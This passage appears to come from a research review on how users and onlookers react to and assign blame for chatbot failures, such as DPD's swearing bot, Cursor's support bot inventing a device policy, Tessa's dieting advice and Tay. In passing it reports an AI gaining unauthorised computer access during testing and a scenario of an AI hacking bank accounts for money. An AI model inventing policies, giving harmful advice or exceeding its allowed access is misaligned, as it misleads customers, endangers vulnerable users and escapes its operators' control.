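The customer asked the chatbot to swear and it agreed, so this was the yea-sayer effect, although news reports often make it sound like the instigator effect by saying that the chatbot swore at him. He found the swearing funny. The technical error came first and was worse for him, since he still didn't know where his parcel was. A tracking page that failed to find the parcel would have been just as useless, but it couldn't have written a poem about the failure at his request.

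A polite reply can do a company more damage than a rude one. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to the support address, and "Sam" replied that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was a chatbot, and the policy did not exist. Several customers said they were cancelling before the company corrected the answer. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (Edwards, 2025), in Ars Technica, reports that a co-founder apologised and that Cursor began to label support replies written by AI.

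An ordinary software fault caused the logouts, which on their own were a nuisance. They led to a dispute because the chatbot presented them as a deliberate decision, and customers were angry about a rule that nobody at the company had made.

### Incidents that reached the public

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of such failures in deployed chatbots and similar products. Researchers at the AI testing company Giskard built it by systematically reviewing publicly reported incidents, whereas earlier lists of risks were mostly based on regulations or theory. They annotated the conversations and classified the failures from the point of view of the company that had deployed the product.

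Each case has a hazard (what the chatbot did) and a harm (how that hurt the company). The hazards include misinformation, discrimination, violent or toxic language, conduct that damages the brand, unsettling exchanges and bad guidance for vulnerable people. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and damage to reputation was the most common harm.

The second result follows partly from how the researchers found their cases. The collection includes only incidents that became public, and publicity is what damages a reputation. If a chatbot gives a thousand customers the wrong deadline for returns and nobody publicises it, those customers lose money but the case never appears. The first result is less affected, and may even be an underestimate, because a dull false statement attracts less attention than an insult.

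Le Jeune and colleagues then ran existing moderation systems and filters on the conversations to see whether they would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection. The two support cases suggest why. A filter for offensive language could easily have caught the DPD chatbot's swearing, but Sam's answer was courteous, and a filter could have stopped it only by checking it against Cursor's real policies. Since misinformation is the most common hazard, filters for toxic language address the smaller part of the problem.

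### When the operator changes the bot or gives the order

An accident produced the closest thing to a direct comparison between static software and a generative chatbot in the same job. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted bot and tested it in a trial with about 700 women, which found that it helped. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published screenshots in which Tessa recommended weekly weigh-ins and a daily calorie deficit. Such advice is common in diet books but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

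The charity took Tessa down. NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (Wells, 2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI to it in 2022. Cass said this was part of its contract, while the charity said nobody had consulted it about the change. The bot kept its name, purpose and audience, but it now produced replies differently, so the trial results applied to a version that users were no longer talking to. This is one case rather than an experiment.

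Sometimes the model follows its instructions correctly and the operator's instructions are the problem, as with WhatsApp's hidden support instructions in October 2026. This is hard to detect from outside. For example, if the shop orders Mia never to mention that customers can phone a member of staff, a customer who asks for a person gets a friendly suggestion to try again tomorrow. The customer might take this for a misunderstanding and rephrase the question several times.

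On a menu, the customer could at least read all the options and see that there was no phone number. Customers can't see Mia's instructions, and each evasive reply is worded differently. A more capable model would not help, because it would follow them more reliably.

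## How do users react, compared with a fault in ordinary software?

Suppose three customers ask the shop about the same late parcel. One sees an error message on the tracking page, the second gets no reply from Mia, and the third gets a sneer from her about poor planning. If the sneer causes the most anger, customers could be reacting to the chatbot or to the insult. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare the error message with Mia's silence, since both are technical errors, and then the silence with the sneer. An insulting tracking page would be hard to test, because somebody at the shop would have to write the insult, and customers could reasonably blame that person.

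Most user experiments make a narrower comparison, either between two errors by the same machine or between a human-like chatbot and a plainer one. Two others come closer to a comparison with static software.

### Buttons, a treasure hunt and older work on blame

In *How Interaction Mechanism and Error Responses Influence Users’ Responses to Customer Service* (2024), 416 German participants used a clothing shop's chatbot called Mika to track a parcel, check a gift card and find out what a return would cost. One version relied mainly on typed messages and the other mainly on buttons. Both included two deliberate misunderstandings, where Mika asked the user to rephrase whatever they had entered and then gave the right answer.

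Participants rated the button version of the bot higher than the typing version on every measure, including warmth, competence, satisfaction and willingness to use it again. The researchers had expected the opposite, because typing resembles human conversation. But those who typed also reported more errors, 3.31 on average compared with 1.89, a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations. Participants also found the buttons easier to use, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the difference in satisfaction remained clear. Participants may therefore have been reacting to more faults, rather than judging the same fault more harshly.

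Mika's button version was close to static software, though it had a name and a picture. The typed version was an intent-based bot, so it couldn't invent a refund policy or insult anyone. The experiment shows that free text can annoy people when it works badly, but it offers little evidence about reactions to inappropriate content.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, studied an ordinary app with no chatbot. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone navigation app and encouraged them to think of it as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they gave each student a rank of either 1st or 68th out of 74, regardless of the real result.

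Losing made the game less pleasant but had no significant effect on how deliberately students thought the app had acted. Less sociable students saw less intention in the app after losing than after winning, the opposite of what one would expect if they were looking for something to blame. With about 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a real effect. The question about deliberate action is also an imperfect measure of blame, and the study included no question about the company or the developer.

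The older research that Jia and colleagues review gives reasons to expect users to blame either the computer or themselves. People tend to take credit for success and blame failure on something else, such as a computer. However, people who regard a program as a simple tool tend to hold themselves responsible for what happens. A customer who mistypes an order number on a form may blame themselves, while one whose message Mia misunderstands may blame Mia. Neither of these experiments tested whether chatbots and static software differ in this way.

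The direct evidence is very limited. Neither study compared users' reactions to the same fault in an open-ended chatbot and in a form or menu, and neither involved offensive content. Any further conclusions have to rest on indirect comparisons.

### A silent assistant and an offensive joke

*Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) compared reactions to different errors by the same machine. It used a voice assistant rather than a text chatbot, and participants only imagined the exchange. In the first of four studies, 268 people in the United States imagined asking the assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. The assistant either made a technical error, told an offensive joke or told a harmless one. The second study repeated this with 339 people from a different recruitment service. The table gives participants' average willingness to use the assistant again, on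 a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the assistant did | Intended as | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the command three times, then gave up | Minor technical error | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Did not respond at all | Severe technical error | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | Minor social error | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Told a racist joke about people of colour | Severe social error | 3.46 | 2.35 |

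Willingness depended heavily on how severe a social error was, but not on how severe a technical error was. The gap between the two offensive jokes was about 1.0 standard deviations in the first study and 1.3 in the second. People also liked the assistant nearly as much after the joke about blondes as after a harmless one (5.10 and 5.32 in the second study), and the difference could be due to chance.

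Mueller and colleagues conclude that severe errors hurt whether they are social or technical, while minor social errors draw milder reactions than minor technical ones. This may understate the effect of the racist joke, which in the second study left people 1.17 points less willing to use the assistant than silence did. The researchers report no test of that difference, but with nearly 70 people in each group it is unlikely to be chance. The first study found no such gap, but its participants distinguished less sharply between technical and social mistakes when asked what had gone wrong, so their answers may be less reliable.

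The labels "minor" and "severe" are also hard to compare across the two types of error. An assistant that fails to tell a joke causes a moment's awkwardness. A truly severe technical error, such as sending a patient to hospital on the wrong day, could have drawn a much stronger reaction.

The third study used songs instead of jokes. Its 301 participants imagined that the assistant ignored their request, played a song with explicit lyrics, or played an unobjectionable one. They rated the assistant that played the explicit song as much more competent than the one that ignored the request (4.29 versus 2.92), but were only slightly more willing to use it again (4.26 versus 3.80, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation).

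In both the joke and music scenarios, the assistant that made the social error still did what the user had asked, telling a joke or playing a song, while the assistant that made the technical error produced nothing. Participants may have been giving the first assistant credit for finishing the task rather than forgiving its poor taste.

In the last study, 337 people imagined asking an assistant for gift ideas for a friend. In the social error scenario, the assistant filled the basket with a T-shirt that read "Keep calm and hit her", socks with marijuana leaves and a calendar of nude pictures. In the technical error scenario, it suggested nothing. People who considered the error fairly mild rated the assistant that chose offensive gifts as more competent than the one that suggested nothing. This advantage disappeared at a severity rating of about 4.5 out of 7.

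When the assistant didn't explain its choices and people judged the error to be of average severity, they rated the two assistants about equally competent but were 0.91 points less willing to use the one that had picked the offensive gifts. A social error can therefore make people less willing to use a machine even when they don't consider it less capable.

### Do people expect too little of machines to take offence?

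Mueller and colleagues explain the milder reactions by what people expect. Earlier research found that people credit machines with an ability to think but not with warmth or feeling. On this view, a technical error damages people's trust in the machine's ability to think, while a tasteless joke only confirms that it lacks social sensitivity. People don't overlook a racist joke, however, and they take it as evidence that the machine lacks intelligence as well.

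The researchers' own measurements support only part of this explanation. The music study measured cognitive trust (whether users believe the assistant can do the job) separately from affective trust (whether they believe it cares about them and has principles). If people expected no feeling from the assistant, its silence should have damaged mainly their cognitive trust. But affective trust was also lowest after the silence, at 2.71, compared with 3.73 after the explicit song and 3.93 after the unobjectionable one. People may have felt snubbed by the silence, or their annoyance may have affected all their answers.

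Some real incidents fit the explanation. The DPD customer found the chatbot's swearing funny, but he still had no parcel. Cursor's customers cancelled because of a polite answer that was false. For someone with a practical problem, wrong information can easily matter more than rude words.

Other cases don't fit this pattern. The companion app user who mentioned a bullied daughter and got a remark about Monday in reply was very frustrated, although the remark was less offensive than a joke about blondes. Companion apps offer sympathy, so the user had good reason to expect it, and a cold reply is a failure of the service itself, much like a tracking page that can't find the parcel.

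Users' reactions probably also depend on whether they are the target. Participants in the joke studies imagined hearing a remark about a group, and the results held when the researchers controlled for ethnicity and, in the second study, hair colour. But Tay insulted Zoe Quinn personally, and Replika's reviewers described unwanted sexual messages addressed to them. These cases show that low expectations of machines don't always prevent such anger, though not how common it is.

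### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

If people are lenient because they expect little of a machine, a name and a face could make them less lenient by raising their expectations. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found this among angry customers. The study began with 461,689 conversations between a phone company's chatbot and its customers in one European country in 2016 and 2017. Customers had rated 34,639 of these, averaging 2.16 stars out of five. The bot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page that listed her likes and dislikes.

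All the customers used the same bot, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a plainer one. Instead, they counted how often each customer used its name, as a sign of treating it like a person, and measured anger with a list of words. More frequent use of the name was linked to lower ratings only among customers who showed anger.

This evidence is fairly weak despite the huge sample. Customers rarely used the bot's name, and the result was barely statistically significant. Some of the anger arose during the chat, so a bad conversation could have led a customer both to address the bot sharply by name and to give it one star.

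The four experiments that followed are more informative, because the researchers chose which bot each person saw. In the first, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. Some read a version designed to make them angry, in which the delivery had also been late and customer service had passed them from one employee to another. Everyone then used a simulated chat with either "Jamie", which had a face and wrote "I", or "the Automated Customer Service Center", which had no face and didn't use "I".

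Angry participants gave Jamie, the human-like bot, 2.09 stars and the automated centre 2.58, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Calm participants gave Jamie slightly more stars, though that difference could be due to chance. In a parallel experiment, people who had read a sad story gave the human-like bot more stars (2.53 against 1.90). The lower rating for Jamie therefore seems to come from anger specifically, not from bad mood in general.

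Crolic and colleagues trace the penalty to disappointed expectations. In another experiment, with 171 people, expectations before the chat were higher for Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than for the automated centre (4.94), but afterwards participants judged the two about equally effective. Jamie fell short of expectations among both calm and angry people, but only the angry ones were less willing to buy the camera after Jamie (2.73) than after the automated centre (3.57). The researchers suggest that anger makes people readier to blame and punish. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a test of whether the expectations worked differently in angry and calm people was not significant.

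The penalty disappeared when the bot fully answered the customer's questions or warned people beforehand that it was only a bot and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. Without this warning, angry people rated the company 3.90 after dealing with Jamie and 4.63 after dealing with the automated centre. With the warning, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25.

At worst, these bots offered vague information and promised that an employee would get in touch. None of them insulted anyone or gave a false answer. The participants were angry about what had happened before the chat, and the human-like design determined how much that anger affected their view of the bot and the company.

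### When human-likeness softens a failure

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, reach nearly the opposite practical conclusion. They reasoned that a minor error will seem more normal from a human-like chatbot, because people expect humans to make mistakes. A user who finds the error normal has less reason to look for its cause, and so stays more satisfied. Two experiments generally supported this.

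On this theory, a customer who tells Mia that Tuesday is best and gets an answer about Thursday might let it pass, as they would with a shop assistant. If a form changed the day, they might wonder what was broken. The experiments compared more human-like chatbots with less human-like ones and didn't include a form, so applying the theory to static software is only a guess. Brendel and colleagues recommend human-like design especially for chatbots that run on language models, because these are more likely to make errors than robust scripted bots.

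Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, studied more serious failures and included a human employee for comparison. They showed 286 business students in Asia a picture of a chat in which an agent failed to book a restaurant table. The students rated how strongly they would avoid the restaurant, from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.31 when the agent was human, 5.62 for a chatbot with a name and a face, and 5.95 for a plain one. The type of agent explained about 9% of the variation in answers.

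The three agents differed only when the booking was for a wedding anniversary. For an ordinary dinner, they did about equally badly. In a second study, with 169 people in Britain, a human-like bot drew less avoidance than a plain one when both wrote in a friendly style ("Yes, Dear. Happy to help"), at 4.92 compared with 5.66. When both wrote in a businesslike style, human-likeness made no clear difference.

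The largest effects were among 176 patients at a hospital in South Asia who imagined a chatbot failing to get them an appointment. When they imagined recovering from heart surgery, their score for avoiding the clinic was 3.04 after a human-like bot failed and 5.07 after a plain one did. When they imagined minor tooth pain, the scores were 3.66 and 3.97, too close to tell apart.

The participants read a booklet with a picture of a chat and never had to find another doctor, so their answers may partly reflect which bot they found more pleasant. Taken literally, the results mean that the human-like bot did less damage when it failed a heart patient than when it failed someone with toothache. That is hard to believe of real patients, who would still have no appointment, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

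Kuanr and colleagues attribute the difference to distress. They argue that people feel more able to work things out with an agent that seems human, and are therefore less upset when it fails. In the British study, distress accounted for part of the effect. This explanation is compatible with Brendel and colleagues' explanation, because an error that seems normal is also likely to be less upsetting.

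### Strangeness, frustration and swearing

A human-like chatbot can also unsettle people when it fails. The "uncanny valley" is a theory from robotics that people warm to a machine as it becomes more human-like, until it is nearly human and its remaining flaws make it eerie. In *Understanding the Impact that Response Failure has on How Users Perceive Anthropomorphic…*, Diederich, Lembcke and colleagues (2021) tested whether an error could make a chatbot seem eerie in this way.

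In one study, researchers asked 169 people, mostly students at a German university, to cancel an order through a chatbot, and analysed 165 of the responses. Some used "Laura", which had a picture, wrote with emoji and paused as though typing. Others used a machine-like version. For half the participants, the bot twice failed to understand the request before cancelling the order. One participant complained of having to ask "a thousand times".

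The failure made both bots seem less human, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, and slightly more uncanny. On a nine-point scale of how familiar the bot felt, the score for Laura, the human-like bot, fell by 1.59 points, while the machine-like bot's fell by 0.42. Laura still felt more familiar and less uncanny than the machine-like bot after failing, and there was no sudden plunge like the one the theory predicts.

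The study also makes other research harder to interpret. If an error makes a chatbot seem less human, then perceived humanness partly depends on how well the conversation went. A link between perceived humanness and satisfaction could therefore arise because users enjoy human-like bots, or because they see a bot that works well as more human. Experiments that assign people to different designs reduce this problem, but only if they compare the designs rather than relying on users' ratings of how human the bot seemed.

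About 10% of users are aggressive towards chatbots, for instance by swearing when a chatbot makes an error, according to *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). This is a share of users, not messages, so it isn't comparable with the figure for CarbonBot.

In the first experiment, 175 people used either a human-like or a plain bot that worked correctly, and neither frustration nor aggression increased. In the second, with 201 people, both bots made a series of errors. Frustration with these errors led to aggression, and impulsive people were more likely to turn aggressive once frustrated. These findings concern people with a task to complete, so they don't contradict the evidence that a female persona attracts sexual harassment even when nothing has gone wrong.

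*F\*\*\* You!* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that human-like design reduced this frustration indirectly, by making people less dissatisfied, but also increased it directly. A customer might enjoy talking to a human-like bot more than to a plain one, yet find it more frustrating when the human-like bot doesn't understand a simple sentence.

In *Who's Bad?*, Hildebrandt, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023) found no effect of perceived humanness on anger or frustration. Whether or not the bot made errors, people who saw it as more human were less inclined to complain about it to others, because it had come closer to their expectations. This is hard to reconcile with Crolic and colleagues' view that human-likeness raises expectations that the bot then fails to meet. One possible reason for the difference is that Crolic and colleagues measured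 expectations before the chat, whereas a user who looks back on a pleasant conversation may feel that it was what they had expected.

The practical advice has also changed. When TU Dresden (2024) publicised the research on aggression, Alfred Benedikt Brendel, who led it, urged developers to be cautious about human-like design. Two years later, his group recommended human-like design for error-prone chatbots. The two positions are compatible if human-likeness helps users overlook an occasional error but makes repeated errors more frustrating.

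### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different situations.

| Study | What went wrong | How people took part | What they rated | Effect of a more human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crolic and colleagues, experiments | Vague or incomplete help | Simulated chat, some after an anger-inducing story | Stars, the company, willingness to buy | Worse for angry people, little difference for calm ones |
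| Brendel and colleagues (2026) | Minor errors | Two experiments | Satisfaction | Protected satisfaction |
| Kuanr and colleagues | A booking failed completely | Looked at a picture of a chat | Avoidance of the brand | Less avoidance, mainly when the stakes were high or the style friendly |
| Diederich and colleagues | Two misunderstandings, then success | Live chat | Familiarity, uncanniness, satisfaction | Familiarity fell further but stayed higher |
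| Hildebrandt and colleagues | Errors or no errors | Online experiment with chatbots | Intention to complain to others | Fewer complaints, with or without errors |

Prior mood is the best-supported explanation, because Crolic and colleagues varied it within a single experiment and the effect of human-likeness changed with it. The other studies didn't try to make people angry before the chat. Someone with a first, simple question has no grievance, but a customer who has already spent an hour on hold may see a friendly chatbot that can't solve the problem as another obstacle.

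Severity alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Kuanr and colleagues found that human-likeness helped most when a heart patient couldn't get an appointment, where it should have backfired if it helped only with small slips. The number of errors may matter more, since a single mistake can seem more normal than several in a row.

The bot's manner could also account for part of the difference. Jamie had a deliberately neutral expression and offered little beyond a name, a face and the word "I". In the British study, similar human-like features also brought no benefit without a friendly style. Jamie may have raised people's expectations without offering the warmth that softened reactions to the failure in the restaurant chats. This explanation is untested, because neither team varied anger and friendliness in the same experiment.

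The choice of measure also matters, because a star rating given straight after a chat reflects how the conversation felt, while brand avoidance concerns a future decision. Someone might give Mia one star and keep using the shop because it is cheap. None of the experiments followed participants to see whether they stayed away.

A single experiment could settle much of the dispute by exposing angry and calm customers to the same failure from a friendly chatbot, a businesslike one and a plain web form. Some people would see one mistake and others several. The form would also supply the missing comparison with static software.

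### Recovery after a failure

Trust in a chatbot can recover quickly when the fault is an ordinary misunderstanding. Følstad and colleagues had 257 people complete three tasks with a prototype chatbot for banking and insurance. For some participants, it failed to understand them on the first, second or third task; for the rest, it had no failures. After a failure, participants' mood worsened and they trusted the chatbot less for that task, but both measures improved once it handled the next task. Overall trust at the end was lower the more recent the failure was.

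In the banking experiment, the importance of the task had no effect on people's ratings after the interaction, whereas the stakes strongly affected how Kuanr and colleagues' participants reacted. One reason may be that most people in the banking experiment later saw the bot succeed at something, while the restaurant and hospital chats ended in failure. The two studies also addressed different questions, since the banking experiment used only one bot design and so couldn't test whether high stakes favour a human-like bot over a plain one.

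Nearly all of these experiments used mild service failures, such as a misunderstood request or a failed booking. Mueller and colleagues tested offensive content, but only with imagined scenarios and a voice assistant. Researchers have an ethical reason not to let a chatbot harass or threaten volunteers, so the evidence is weakest for the most serious failures.

Customers may take longer to forget an insult than a misunderstanding. When a bot misreads a request and then gets it right, the customer has what they came for. If Mia sneers at a customer and then correctly reports that the parcel will arrive on Saturday, the customer has the delivery date but has still been insulted.

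## Whom do onlookers blame, and does the damage spread?

A customer who gets a sneering reply from Mia may post a screenshot of it, and thousands of onlookers will then decide whose fault it was. They can blame the chatbot, the shop that operates it, the company that developed its model, the customer (who may have provoked the reply) or nobody. If the tracking page had shown the wrong delivery date, nearly everyone would blame the shop rather than the page.

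*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users), offers some support for this contrast. It cites earlier research in which users of conventional interfaces overwhelmingly blamed the company or its designers. Chatbot users instead divided the blame among the company, the model and themselves. One called the behaviour "the LLM's nature to respond to input", and another thought the company's disclaimer left its responsibility in a "grey area". These results come from different studies, so something other than the chatbot may explain the difference. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants also distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

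Onlookers sometimes blame software that isn't a chatbot. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's first round of COVID-19 vaccinations reached only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Managers blamed "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", as Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024).

### What people say in surveys

In 2024, YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gave inaccurate information. Just over half (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, and 26% chose its developer. Only 3% chose the customers, and another 3% said nobody was to blame.

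The same survey contains a rare direct comparison with static software. In it, 71% of respondents said companies should generally be held responsible for incorrect information from chatbots, compared with 76% for customer service staff and 79% for websites. In Britain the figures were 81% for chatbots and 88% for websites, and in France 57% and 67%. People were slightly less willing to hold a company responsible for its chatbot than for its website, though most did so for both. Since the question was about incorrect information, the answers may not apply to insults.

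A more recent YouGov survey asked people in Britain who bore the most responsibility after AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose computers the AI had entered. The developer and the operator were the same company, so the survey can't show how people would divide blame between the two roles.

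People also hold companies responsible in more serious cases. DOAR (2026), an American litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said that a company should bear responsibility when a chatbot it owns plays a role in a suicide. Older people were more likely to say so, and people who knew AI well were less likely.

When a chatbot posts in public, onlookers may also blame the social media platform. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 adults to rank the platform and three others by how responsible they were for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform first, though about a third ranked it second.

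Neither of YouGov's published breakdowns includes a figure for the AI itself. Researchers have to include the chatbot as a possible answer to find out whether people blame it.

### When the chatbot is a candidate

Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven events reported in the media, such as a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version in which the violation occurred and others a version in which it didn't. Those who read about the violation attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the users.

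This result is a change in ratings, so it doesn't show that people blamed the AI most. Participants could have blamed the organisation more than the AI in both versions. Many were also unsure that anyone had done wrong. Even when the violation occurred, only 43.5% were sure it was a moral violation.

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compares reactions to machines and humans using 18 short scenes, adapted so that a machine did what a person had done. In one, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans, and in the human version a worker at the kiosk says it. Across the scenes, participants blamed the machines less than the humans and more often saw nothing wrong in what the machines did. The machines included robots and decision-making programs, so the finding isn't specific to chatbots.

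People can still blame a machine more than the person using it. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. The AI had chosen a harmful way to carry out a harmless request. Onlookers might judge DPD's customer differently, because the chatbot swore at his request.

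Joo tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read cases based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility by percentage among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share was 3.81 percentage points higher and the company's was 2.95 points lower.

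That was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about a nameless program that decided the order of vaccinations. Others read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The human description raised the AI's fault rating by 0.66 points and didn't significantly change anyone else's.

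The third study, with 101 people, concerned an AI that showed violent videos to young children, and participants again divided 100% of the blame. When the AI was presented as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player, its share rose and the company's fell, each by about a third of a standard deviation. These results are fragile, because both barely passed a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have passed the usual two-tailed test. In all three studies, people assigned less blame to the AI than to the humans involved.

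### How the question shapes the answer

Some of the disagreement about the company's blame comes from whether blame is measured as a rating or as a share of the total. Suppose an onlooker rates the shop's fault for the sneer at 6 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 2, which gives the shop 75% of the total. The shop then gives the chatbot a face and a list of hobbies, and the onlooker raises the chatbot's rating to 4 but leaves the shop's at 6. The shop's share falls to 60%.

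When shares of blame must total 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller one for someone else, but the arithmetic doesn't determine whose share falls. In both of Joo's studies that used this format, the company's share fell and the programmer's didn't, so there may also be a real effect. Joo advises caution because the result depended on how people could answer.

The options people are given also affect whom they can blame. The bank-hacking experiment offered only the AI and its user, so people who blamed the developer couldn't say so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, treats an AI system and the company that deploys it as a single party, alongside the user and the victim, so jurors can't blame the machine without also blaming the company. YouGov asked who was most to blame, so someone who held the operator and the developer almost equally responsible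 still had to pick one.

"Blame" can also mean several things. The mock jurors considered whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. An onlooker could say that the chatbot caused the sneer and that the shop should have prevented it, so whom they named in a survey would depend on which of the two it asked about.

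### Does a machine's error hurt the brand less?

Two research teams started from the idea that people don't hold a program fully responsible because they see little intention or control in it. The teams disagreed about what this means for the company.

Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, found that customers blamed the company more for a service failure if they had dealt with a chatbot rather than a human, and that their main emotion was frustration.

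*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) suggests that some of the anger at a brand's error disappears if an algorithm made it. Across several experiments, people thought better of the brand in that case than when its staff had made the same error. In one, 157 people read that a retailer had run a charity appeal that called COVID-19 "the Chinese Virus". They could then donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. A separate study found no such difference when nothing had gone wrong, so people weren't just fonder of companies that used algorithms.

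The advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a name, learned from data or interacted with customers. The table shows average opinions of the brand, where higher numbers are better.

| What went wrong | Staff at fault | Plain algorithm at fault | Algorithm with an added feature at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investment company lost customers' money | 3.63 | 4.25 | 3.74 (named "Charles") |
| Twitter showed users offensive tweets | 4.20 | 4.76 | 4.21 (learned from past data) |
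| A fashion shop's stylists misled customers | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with it | 3.82 | 3.41 (interacted with customers) |

In another experiment, a university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. When the error was using the wrong test scores, people judged the university less harshly if an algorithm had made it than if staff had (4.46 versus 3.99, with higher scores being milder). When the error was in judging applicants' personalities, people judged the university more harshly if an algorithm had made it (3.76 versus 4.28).

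An open-ended chatbot usually has most of these features at once, and choosing a suitable tone is a matter of judgement too. A shop therefore shouldn't expect people to be as lenient as they were towards plain algorithms, although none of the experiments combined all these features.

The Twitter experiment comes closest to comparing a chatbot with static software. The error involved offensive content, and the gap between the two algorithms was about 0.36 standard deviations. But both algorithms only selected tweets that people had written, and an algorithm that ranks tweets is very different from a form or a menu. It is also unclear why learning from data made a difference, since participants who read that the algorithm learned didn't see the source of the error as significantly more human.

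The researchers propose that people see less agency (the capacity to intend and act) in an algorithm, hold it less responsible and so think better of the brand. In an experiment about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars, opinions of the carmaker were 0.42 points higher when an algorithm was at fault, but this explanation accounted for only 0.13 of those points.

The two teams' results conflict less than they first appear to. Pavone and colleagues studied customers' interactions with chatbots, and interaction is one of the conditions under which the advantage Srinivasan and Abi found for algorithms disappeared. The teams also measured different things, and a customer who holds a shop fully responsible for its chatbot can still think well of the shop.

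The studies disagree more directly about human-like design. Pavone and colleagues suggest that human-like visual cues might reduce the blame on the company. In another study, however, naming an algorithm "Charles" lowered people's opinion of the investment company and cut their donations through it from $2.05 to $1.60, out of a possible $5. Both could be true if a name gives onlookers someone else to blame but also makes the incident seem worse. No experiment has measured blame and brand opinion together for the same chatbot with and without a name.

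Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should say after an error. When an algorithm had caused the cruise control fault, people thought better of the carmaker if it promised more technological supervision (4.71) rather than more supervision by managers (4.13). Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, an article for the University of Texas, quotes Srinivasan's advice that it may be wiser not to publicise human supervision. She also warns companies that give a program a name and a personality to plan for damage control. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show which kind of supervision would prevent the next error.

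### Whom the press blamed for Tay

In YouGov's survey, almost nobody blamed customers for a chatbot's false information. The coverage of Tay was very different because a crowd had deliberately provoked the chatbot. Within days, Scherer (2016) observed in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* that the media had focused overwhelmingly on the people who talked to Tay rather than on those who designed it.

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) later measured this in 56 news stories from 13 online outlets in Spanish and English. Three people coded each story for whom it presented as responsible and whom it presented as harmed.

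| What the story said | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Twitter users were responsible | 40% |
| Microsoft was responsible | 17% |
| The interaction between people and software set off the failure | 18% |
| Tay's learning code failed | 14% |
| Tay was a human being or "baby robot" harmed by abusers | 33% |
| Tay's posts harmed women or ethnic and religious groups | 12% |

The researchers conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. Many stories repeated the company's account of a coordinated attack, and 21% repeated what its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said about the future of AI in a conference speech. The 40% figure alone is weak evidence of bias, since users did goad Tay. Stories were also nearly three times as likely to present the chatbot as a victim as to mention the groups it had insulted, which is stronger evidence.

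The sample is small, and the researchers chose the outlets partly for their readership in Spain. They date the sample from April to November 2016, which would exclude the first week of coverage, when Microsoft launched Tay and withdrew it twice. They also did not compare this coverage with that of an ordinary software failure, so the press may be just as ready to repeat a company's explanation of a crashed website.

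Neff and Nagy divide Twitter users' comments about Tay into two broad groups. Some treated Tay as a victim and blamed humanity, Twitter or the millennial generation for corrupting it. One wrote that Microsoft had no reason to apologise because Tay "just held up a mirror". Others treated Tay as a threat and compared it to the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy don't report how common each view was.

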